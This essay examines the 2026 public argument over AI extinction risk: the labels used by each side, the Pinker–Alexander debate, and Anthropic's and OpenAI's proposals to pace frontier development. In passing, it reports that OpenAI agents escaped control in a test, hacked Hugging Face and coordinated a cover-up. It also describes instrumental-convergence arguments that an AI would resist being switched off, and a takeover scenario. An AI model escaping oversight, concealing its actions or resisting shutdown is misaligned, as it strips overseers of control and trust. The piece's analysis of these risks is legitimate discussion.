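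Defenders of the word "doomer" are right that a movement needs a name, and that its critics shouldn't have to wait for it to choose one. This justifies sentences such as "doomers gave money to both candidates", though a less insulting name would be better. It doesn't justify using the word in an argument about whether AI is dangerous, because there the speaker needs to refer to a claim, which he can state in about as few words.

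### The memo in the White House

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread had 173 million views by later that month, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hubinger publicly supported Coxon and that the Pentagon rejected the warning.

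President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. His adviser David Sacks had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). The phrase adapts President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex", a warning about the influence of the armed forces and their suppliers. Sacks was therefore accusing doomers of having a vested interest in the danger as well as exaggerating it.

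Other versions were cruder. In a CNN headline reproduced in SUGATA AI's *AI and the end of humanity?*, a Trump official answers "OK, 'doomer'". The phrase copies "OK boomer", which young people say to older people to dismiss their views without arguing. Doescher's *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (2026), an opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, also had a longer headline that began "Doomers worry AI is too powerful". Together, the two titles present these fears as alternatives, but a person can worry both that nobody will be able to control the most capable systems and that China will have better ones than the United States.

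Later in September a memo began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The adviser's main target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time and has funded a good deal of AI safety research. He wrote that it had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". He named Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and his sister Daniela, its president, among the people who had built the movement's network. The reporters used the word "doomerism" for what Trump's allies wanted Amodei to represent.

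Some of the memo is accurate. Effective altruists do worry about animals, including shrimp, and about people who haven't been born yet. Daniela Amodei's husband once ran a philanthropic organisation that gave money to AI safety. But the memo does not directly connect Dario Amodei with the views on shrimp, abortion or the rights of digital minds that it lists to alarm conservatives. He says he is not an effective altruist, and his sister Daniela has said she doesn't identify with the term.

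Even if the adviser were right about all of it, and Amodei did care more about shrimp than about families, Anthropic's models would be no easier or harder to control. A reader who dislikes effective altruism has a reason to vote against its candidates, but she still needs to find out whether the warning is correct.

Amodei is also an odd example of a doomer. He holds the first of the four beliefs, but he also runs a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI, talks about how much good AI could do, and has asked for development to slow down rather than stop permanently. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that White House staff had advised against a meeting with Trump because "Dario's a little too weird", which is a comment about him rather than a prediction about AI.

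Johnston thinks the campaign against people like Amodei was partly organised. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts, then sorted them into nine lines of attack, including one that called effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups that the AI industry funds.

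The sudden increase is weaker evidence of coordination than the links are, because Coxon's thread had prompted many people to discuss AI at once, and opponents who had never spoken to each other would have replied in the same week. Johnston also searched for accounts that were promoting these attacks, so his collection can't show how common the attacks were among critics of AI safety. He found several busy critics with no known connection to the industry, including a few on the left. He also acknowledges that well-funded groups are working hard to spread warnings about AI.

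The attempt to portray concern about AI as left-wing hadn't worked on voters by mid-September. In polling that Hashim and colleagues cite, 17 percent of Trump's voters and 17 percent of Kamala Harris's thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity.

### Pinker and Alexander

The longest public argument about doomers that autumn was between Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, complaining that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he wrote that formal debates reward clever insults, that he had never called Alexander paranoid, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. But he stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios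 are preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material.

Pinker's distinction between ideas and people is good, but the phrase "doomer scenarios" blurs it by classifying ideas according to the sort of person who believes them. The phrase also groups very different scenarios together, so a reader who laughs at the paperclips may not notice that she has been given no reason to dismiss an AI that hacks into a power company.

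Alexander made the debate personal too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and impugn his honour afterwards. He was partly joking, since both men had been comparing the debate to a duel, but he also meant it.

Their arguments are more useful than their labels for each other. Pinker thinks that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an AI that knows everything. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that he needs no theory of intelligence to say that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be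 more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He added that abilities tend to go together in both animals and people, and that the best AI translators are also among the best models at writing sonnets and forecasting elections.

Alexander's predictions about AI progress have been more accurate than Pinker's. In 2022, AI models failed at problems as simple as adding one trophy to two, and Alexander predicted that larger models would solve them. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, and in 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids.

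Pinker's point about experiments still holds. Mathematicians can do most of their work without a laboratory, so a system that only thinks should do best at mathematics. Someone designing a new disease would have to grow and test it, and it might not work. An AI could perhaps get people or machines to do the tests, but a model's score in mathematics doesn't show how long that would take.

They also disagree about what a very capable AI would want. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that he had missed the argument, which they call instrumental convergence. An AI is usually more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, if it has money and computers and nobody switches it off. It may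 therefore resist its owners without any wish to dominate them.

Pinker's own example fits this reply better than it fits his joke. His essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026) opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In it, an AI that hates no one covers the land with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become "too much of an impediment". A sceptic should question whether developers will build an AI with such goals, or fail to notice them, because the story can't show that they will.

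The third disagreement is about numbers. Alexander has put the probability that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) quotes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Shermer (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Pinker, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, asks where the precise-sounding odds come from. They come from judgment, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count. But calling the risk "preposterous" is also an estimate, one close to zero, and it comes from judgment too. For most decisions the gap between 20 and 30 percent hardly matters, and a law that requires companies to test for dangerous abilities might be worth having even at 1 percent.

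Pinker also teases Alexander about dates, remarking that the authors' most likely year was 2027, then six weeks away. But that was their most likely year for AI to overtake people at building AI, and they expected this to take somewhat longer on average. The passage Pinker quotes puts the killings in mid-2030.

Robbins, who writes her review in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, observes that both men think AI is dangerous, that governments should regulate it, and that they should not ban it. So neither man holds the fourth belief, and Alexander's numbers are too low for the second. Apart from the labels, they disagree about whether AI will become able to overpower people, whether it would have a reason to, and whether anyone can usefully put a number on the chance. The answers affect how strict the rules should be and how soon they should start, but whether Alexander is a doomer does not.

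### Where the experts disagree

Their dispute seems to be typical. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; updated September 2026) analysed what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* said about the risks of AI in 493 episodes released between 2018 and 2026. It used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into five kinds: present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. The models then looked for premises on which optimists and pessimists contradicted each other.

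There were 87 optimistic conclusions about extinction and 106 pessimistic ones. The programs compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and found that 82 percent reached incompatible conclusions. About 40 percent of the underlying disagreements were over causes, 26 percent over forecasts, 19 percent over present facts and 11 percent over values.

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks the danger is overstated. He argued that AI will improve gradually and that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. For example, he expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AIs, like a spam filter. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence. He argued separately that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug, and that extinction allows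 no second attempt. Both men think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

In arguments about AI companions, guests seemed to disagree more about values and definitions, such as whether a friendship with a program counts as a friendship, but the sample was too small to be sure.

The method has weaknesses. The language models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76 percent of the conclusions, and speakers left out values more often than any other kind of premise. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is reassuring. But the guests were mostly scientists and people from technology companies. Two guests can agree that extinction would be terrible without ever discussing how much risk of it is worth taking for a cure for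 cancer, a question about values that legislators have to discuss.

For extinction, then, better evidence could change some minds. Koçak and colleagues warn that these disagreements may harden into conflicts of identity, which evidence would do less to resolve. People have the same worry about the word "doomer", but the study didn't test whether labels cause this hardening.

### Deniers and accelerationists

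People who worry about AI have insulting names for their opponents too. Futrelle's 14 September article in *The Nation* calls them "AI risk deniers". The phrase suggests that people who say AI isn't dangerous are refusing to accept a known fact, like those who deny the Holocaust or climate change. It implies that the evidence is so clear that no honest, well-informed person could doubt it.

Whether that is true depends on which risk the speaker means. Futrelle describes how OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control during a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside researchers found that about 1,200 agents took part and planned a cover-up on message boards they had built. Someone who says this never happened is denying a fact. Ajeya Cotra, one of those researchers, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". A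 person can accept every finding in her report and still disagree with that judgment about what comes next. Pinker says the dangers of AI are real but doubts the stories about extinction, so "denier" would be unfair to him, though it is fairer to anyone who calls the whole subject a hoax.

"Accelerationist" is different because some people chose it for themselves. In 2022 a group of technology enthusiasts began to call their outlook "effective accelerationism", a joke at the expense of effective altruism. Others use the word as a criticism, and it can also mean extremists who want to hasten the collapse of society. When Basu writes that Trump "has been an AI accelerationist from the start", the description is accurate if it means that Trump wants AI to advance quickly. It can also suggest that he values speed for its own sake, but Basu attributes more ordinary reasons to him, such as beating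 China, building data centres and keeping the stock market high. These may be bad reasons, but a critic has to answer each of them separately.

Like "doomer", "accelerationist" merges several positions. It can refer to someone who thinks that AI will do enormous good, that the danger is small, or that governments are bad at writing rules for new technology. Taken literally, it describes only people who want companies to go faster than they already do, so it doesn't fit a senator who votes against an audit requirement because she thinks the auditors won't find anything.

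### Is the warning a sales pitch?

The other common reply to warnings about extinction is that they are hype, which AI companies spread because it helps them. Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October) that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years. He thinks its leaders have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that saying AI could end the world flatters them. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts made a similar charge from the right when they suggested that September's alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

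"Hype" means exaggerated publicity, so calling a warning hype claims both that somebody benefits from it and that it is false. Critics usually give evidence for the first claim. Ball has a good point that journalists often reported Coxon's and Hubinger's fears without asking why people who build AI should be experts on the end of the world. But he also writes that the real answer to them is about framing, not probabilities. Better framing wouldn't reduce the risk if its probability were 10 percent.

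In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander separates three versions of the charge: that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that only large companies can afford to follow. He replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio is a professor. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei was discussing whether superintelligence might destroy humanity.

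This refutes the idea that the companies invented the danger, and makes it hard to believe that Amodei is pretending. Companies may still use the warnings to their advantage, because a sincere belief can be good for business and a company can choose which of its beliefs to advertise. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines are also evidence against the charge of distraction.

Knowing a speaker's motive is useful when listeners have to take his word for something. Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof is about to fall in. He would earn thousands of dollars from replacing it, so she shouldn't simply believe him, but she shouldn't conclude that the roof is sound either. She should go up and look, or pay a second roofer who won't get the job. If the beams turn out to be rotten, the first roofer's motive doesn't change that.

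People can check some warnings about AI that way. Anyone who suspects that OpenAI exaggerated the Hugging Face attack to impress customers can read the outside researchers' 91-page report, which draws on tens of thousands of the agents' messages. Nobody can inspect a future extinction, so people have to rely more on experts' judgment about that risk, and it is reasonable to ask what the experts stand to gain. The same question applies to experts who are reassuring. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and Jensen Huang, who has been promoting a more cheerful view of AI, runs the company that sells most of the AI chips.

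## Pause, slow down, pace: the dispute of 2026

In 2023 most of the people who wanted AI companies to hold back worked outside the leading labs, and they asked for a "pause". By late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted limits on their own industry, and the usual word was "pace". Some of the policies proposed under this milder-sounding word would still halt particular kinds of work.

### The six months nobody took

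On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter that Hawley later asked about at the first Senate hearing. The signatories wanted labs to immediately pause the training of stronger models for six months, in a way outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose a "moratorium" if the labs didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July.

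No lab announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. He wrote in *Time* that large training runs should stop indefinitely, everywhere.

Dario Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense" at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls asking what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could hardly deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so he compares studying them for those dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

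That is a good point about research, but the signatories had answered his question. They wanted labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that independent auditors could check, and developers to help lawmakers set up regulators. Neither task required a more capable model. More than three years later, Amodei was asking Congress to require audits.

### From June to November

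Anthropic returned to the subject in June 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company wanted labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to improve the next generation of models.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt.

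Employees of the leading labs published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the tools would be there in case a slowdown ever became necessary. The employees weren't yet asking for one.

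OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this statement and defends the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He argues that if companies and governments don't prepare, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse means to do so. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be needed could accept that argument but might still worry that a government with the power to slow AI would use it for other purposes.

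About six weeks later, Amodei wrote that the time had come. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that labs and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting outside evaluators. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

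He became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, which outlines a law for frontier AI. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give evaluators the same access as employees. After training a much stronger model, a lab would also have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

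As an experiment, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days rather than the 60. It had also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if its security wasn't good enough by then (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their proposal on the same day, 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also want to limit how far AI gets ahead of people. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, according to Faisal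 (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

| Proposal | Who would hold back | What would stop or slow | For how long | Trigger | On whose authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI labs | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | None; it would start immediately | The labs', or governments' if the labs refused |
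| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Developers of frontier AI | Automated AI development | Open, since the request was only for the tools | A future need to slow down | Governments', starting with the United States |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Frontier labs, first in democracies | The growth of AI capabilities | Perhaps a year or two in total | Present dangers | The labs' and governments' together |
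| Amodei, November 2026: proposed law | Frontier labs | Using a much stronger model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | Each such model | Congress's, through an agency |
| Anthropic's own promise, November 2026 | Anthropic | The same use of its newest model | 14 days | Each model that advances the frontier | Anthropic's |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Frontier labs | Going past the next capability threshold | Until safeguards are shown to be sufficient | Reaching the threshold | An agreement among labs |

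Amodei writes that "stopping or pausing AI development" is both infeasible and undesirable. But his waiting period halts one activity for a fixed time, which is a pause in the ordinary sense, and AIAIAI.FYI calls it a "60- to 90-day pause". Anthropic's delay in training its next model is also a pause. Amodei is rejecting a halt to AI development as a whole, and the signatories of 2023 wrote that they weren't calling for one either.

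The proposals differ in what they would halt. The 2023 signatories wanted labs to stop training stronger models. Amodei's waiting period would let a lab train a stronger model, and even sell it, as long as the lab didn't use the model in its own capability research for a while. OpenAI's thresholds could be stricter than either, because a lab could not pass the next threshold until it showed that its safeguards worked, however long that took.

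Journalists described all this in very different terms. VandeHei and Allen's column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) also ran under the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" Nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI had begged anyone to stop them, and both companies had just explained why they would keep building. The day before, Terry (2026) had reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's proposal, or with the favourable replies Altman and Musk gave to Amodei's first essay.

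### What has to be true for pacing to make sense

"Pacing" makes restraint sound like a skill, because a marathon runner who paces herself holds back early so that she can finish well, whereas "slowing down" might mean that she is tired. Amodei adds to this favorable impression by defining pacing as building AI at a "balanced rate". Nobody wants an unbalanced rate, so the definition can't help anyone choose between 14 days and 90.

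People who talk about pacing AI take for granted that development will continue. This fits Amodei's argument that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz replies, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If nobody yet knows how to control a system much more intelligent than people, building it carefully may not be enough. Both Amodei and OpenAI allow for that possibility. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, and Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Readers need to know what evidence would persuade them to stop, because it is hard to hold anyone to such a promise without a test for when it applies.

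They also assume that someone can set the speed. This is a considerable change from the Senate hearings of 2023, where senators treated AI's development as something nobody could stop. The assumption also helps people who want a full pause, because a government that can check that every frontier lab is waiting 90 days can probably check that they are waiting a year.

Checking would be difficult, though. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities, from making chips do arithmetic more efficiently to designing a new model. If a lab's newest model rewrote the program that schedules jobs in the lab's data centre, and every experiment then ran 10 percent faster, an inspector would have to decide whether that counted as improving future models. This is one reason Amodei wants evaluators working inside the labs, where they could see what a model was being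 used for.

The "we" in "We Must Pace the Frontier" could mean Anthropic, the labs together or democratic countries, so it's unclear who would be in charge. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He doesn't think the industry should police itself. Amodei's November proposal partly addresses this objection by giving an agency the power to lengthen the wait, while OpenAI's proposal still relies on the labs to agree among themselves.

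The last assumption is that labs choose their present speed. Each lab has some choice, since Anthropic put off its next model by at least six weeks and OpenAI halted training in July. But Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Two labs might each prefer that both slow down, but a lab that keeps going at full speed can take customers from one that slows, so both keep going.

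Anthropic's 14 days fit this explanation. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be right for everyone, and the Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic can choose its own pace within limits, but only a government or the labs acting together can set one for the whole industry.

### How much would the wait slow anything?

Amodei calls the waiting period a speed limit, but it doesn't set a maximum rate. A 90-day wait could slow development a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose a new model lets a lab's researchers work one and a half times as fast as the old one did. If they keep using the old model during the 90 days, they do work that would have taken 60 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 30 days. A 14-day wait would set them back less than five.

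If models could design and train their successors in two weeks without human help, and older models were too weak to contribute, a lab with no required wait could go through 26 generations in a year. A 14-day wait would cut that to 13, and a 90-day wait to three or four. The rule would therefore slow development only a little while people still do much of the research, and would slow it most if AI took over that research. That makes sense for someone whose main fear is runaway self-improvement, but is less useful to someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast with people in charge.

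### "You need to stop the car!"

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, belongs to the second group. After Amodei's first essay, he imagined a driver going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing down to 50. "You need to stop the car!" Häggström wrote. When he saw the 14-day promise, he decided 50 had been too generous and changed the figure to 85 (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström, 2026).

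Häggström calculates that if people lose control of AI after six more generations of models, and nobody makes any progress during the waits, then six waits of 14 days would delay that loss by 84 days. He calls those assumptions optimistic, and the first example above suggests that he is right about the second, since researchers would go on working with their older models. He would be grateful for three extra months of life if the only alternative were full speed, but he points out that Anthropic could also give up the project.

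Drivers in fog should go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. At 50 kilometres an hour, stopping takes about 30 metres, so slowing to 50 works if visibility is 40 metres but is useless if it is two metres. Häggström's driver can barely see his own hand, which rules out any speed worth driving at. Amodei thinks researchers can see further. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong, and expects more time to let researchers find problems before they become dangerous. So the two men disagree about whether developers would notice that a model was dangerous in time to do something about it. Experiments could help settle this. For example, one team could hide a dangerous goal in a model and another could try to find it.

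The driving metaphor also leaves out competitors. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. People who agree with him call their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander wrote an essay against it, and Mowshowitz and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote replies defending it. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI would keep building, probably with money from Anthropic's former customers. But a leading company would convince far more people of the danger by closing its most valuable project because of it than by publishing an essay about it and then releasing another model. How much a unilateral stop would delay the industry depends on the relative size of these two effects, and nobody has tried one.

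Mowshowitz has a related complaint about Amodei's phrase "race to the top", which means competing to be the most responsible company. Amodei admits that this works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz says Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards good practice and one towards superintelligence. He finds the good practice "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think it justifies speeding up the field.

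OpenAI's proposal has drawn similar criticism. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, Downes, 2026). That goes too far, because a limit that someone can raise still applies until they raise it. Countries raise motorway speed limits when cars and roads improve, but a transport ministry makes that decision, not the drivers. Downes would be right if the labs could loosen the limits whenever they found them inconvenient.

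### Pause, moratorium, ban and slowdown

"Pause" means a temporary stop, so it suggests that the work will resume. That reassures people who want AI's benefits, and it is also why Yudkowsky wanted more than a pause. The word doesn't specify what would end the pause, which was Altman's objection to the 2023 letter. A fixed period is also hard to defend if the problem might take longer to solve.

Temporary stops can also last longer than planned. In January 2012, scientists who had been making bird flu easier to transmit announced a 60-day pause in that research so that governments could discuss the risk, but the pause lasted a year. Opponents of Amodei's 60 to 90 days might fairly ask how long they would last, especially since he wants an agency to be able to extend them, though supporters could answer that the flu research did resume.

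"Moratorium" means much the same as "pause", but it sounds like the act of an authority, which is how the signatories of 2023 used it. It carries little judgment, so either side can use it. Supporters of the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws also called it a moratorium, although it would have delayed regulation, while the 2023 proposal would have made AI companies wait until rules were in place.

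"Ban" is the harshest of these words because it suggests that the activity is wrong and the prohibition permanent, though neither has to be true. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Such a ban could feel permanent if the conditions took 50 years to meet, or be remembered as a pause if they took five. It would also leave most AI unrestricted, so an opponent who calls it a "ban on AI" is misdescribing it.

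"Slowdown" means a lower speed, whoever caused it. People mostly hear the word in news about the economy, where it is something bad that happens to a country. A supporter of Amodei's plan will therefore prefer "pacing", and an opponent "slowdown", though Amodei writes that "we must slow the pace". None of these words specifies which activity would stop. In November Anthropic had delayed training one model, held back another from full internal use and recently paused the general release of new ones. The headline "Anthropic pauses AI" would have fitted all three, but a reader couldn't have told from it that the company was still doing research.

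### "Whoever wins"

In his replies in September 2026, President Trump returned to the language of the race. He talked about "whoever wins" and complained about "negative" forces. Like "doomer", "negative" describes an attitude without addressing whether the danger is real.

The slogan rests on the familiar argument that China may catch up if American labs alone slow down. Amodei doesn't dismiss this. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so he and Trump both accept much of the race frame. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

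That answer depends on the size of the lead. If each generation of models arrived a month late, as in the first example above, a one-year lead would survive several generations, but a two-month lead would be gone after two unless China slowed down as well. Amodei therefore wants both talks and tight controls on chip exports, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. Trump's own administration evidently thinks some dangers are worth discussing with its competitor.

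On 29 September Trump met the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei, at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says it also encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On that reading, the White House accepted considerable checking but no slowdown, and it also cared how the companies talked. Projecting optimism doesn't make a model safer, and might make it harder for an executive who had found a serious problem to say so in public.

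### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Economists use the term when an agency that is supposed to regulate an industry ends up serving it. The American Civil Aeronautics Board is a famous case. It decided which airlines could fly which routes, and between 1938 and 1978 it let no new company become a major national carrier, which benefited the existing airlines.

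Sacks uses the phrase to predict whom the rules would benefit. It doesn't literally fit, because the agency Amodei wants doesn't exist yet and nobody can have captured it. His worry is reasonable, because audits and risk assessments cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion, that the companies want to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

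Amodei wrote in his September essay that a coordinated strategy would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which helps Sacks's case. If every lab slows down together, the leading lab keeps its lead, and according to Karpf that lab was Anthropic.

Other parts of the plan suggest the opposite. The wait would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so a start-up still catching up wouldn't have to wait. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that obeying a federal law shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm. An industry that writes its own rules usually asks for a single national standard and some protection from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who doesn't favor the plan as a whole, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points.

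Sacks uses the charge of regulatory capture against the plan, but the charge alone doesn't show why the remedy should be no rules rather than better ones. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, writes that Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed, but that the solution shouldn't be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress could regulate and still guard against capture by exempting small developers, keeping company staff out of the agency's senior posts for some years and publishing the evaluators' findings.

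Sacks had already questioned the companies' motives in September, when he suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Amodei expected this sort of reply. He wrote in September that Anthropic's warnings had already brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

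### An illegal agreement?

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay, a group of people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

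"Agreement" can mean a shared opinion or a commitment to act together. Altman agreed with Amodei's essay in the first sense. American antitrust law forbids agreements in the second sense, such as a promise by two bakers not to sell bread below a certain price. If one baker writes in the newspaper that bread is too cheap and the other says he is right, they haven't yet promised each other anything, though a judge might look at what they did next. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs in such cases must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just parallel behaviour.

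The subscribers' worry is still serious, because companies have been accused of slowing down technology together before. In 1969 the Justice Department charged the big American carmakers with conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust fumes. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Customers who pay $20 a month for a chatbot would also lose something if its maker privately agreed with rivals to improve it more slowly.

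A good motive might not protect the labs either. A society of engineers banned its members from bidding on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence and said the engineers should take their argument to Congress.

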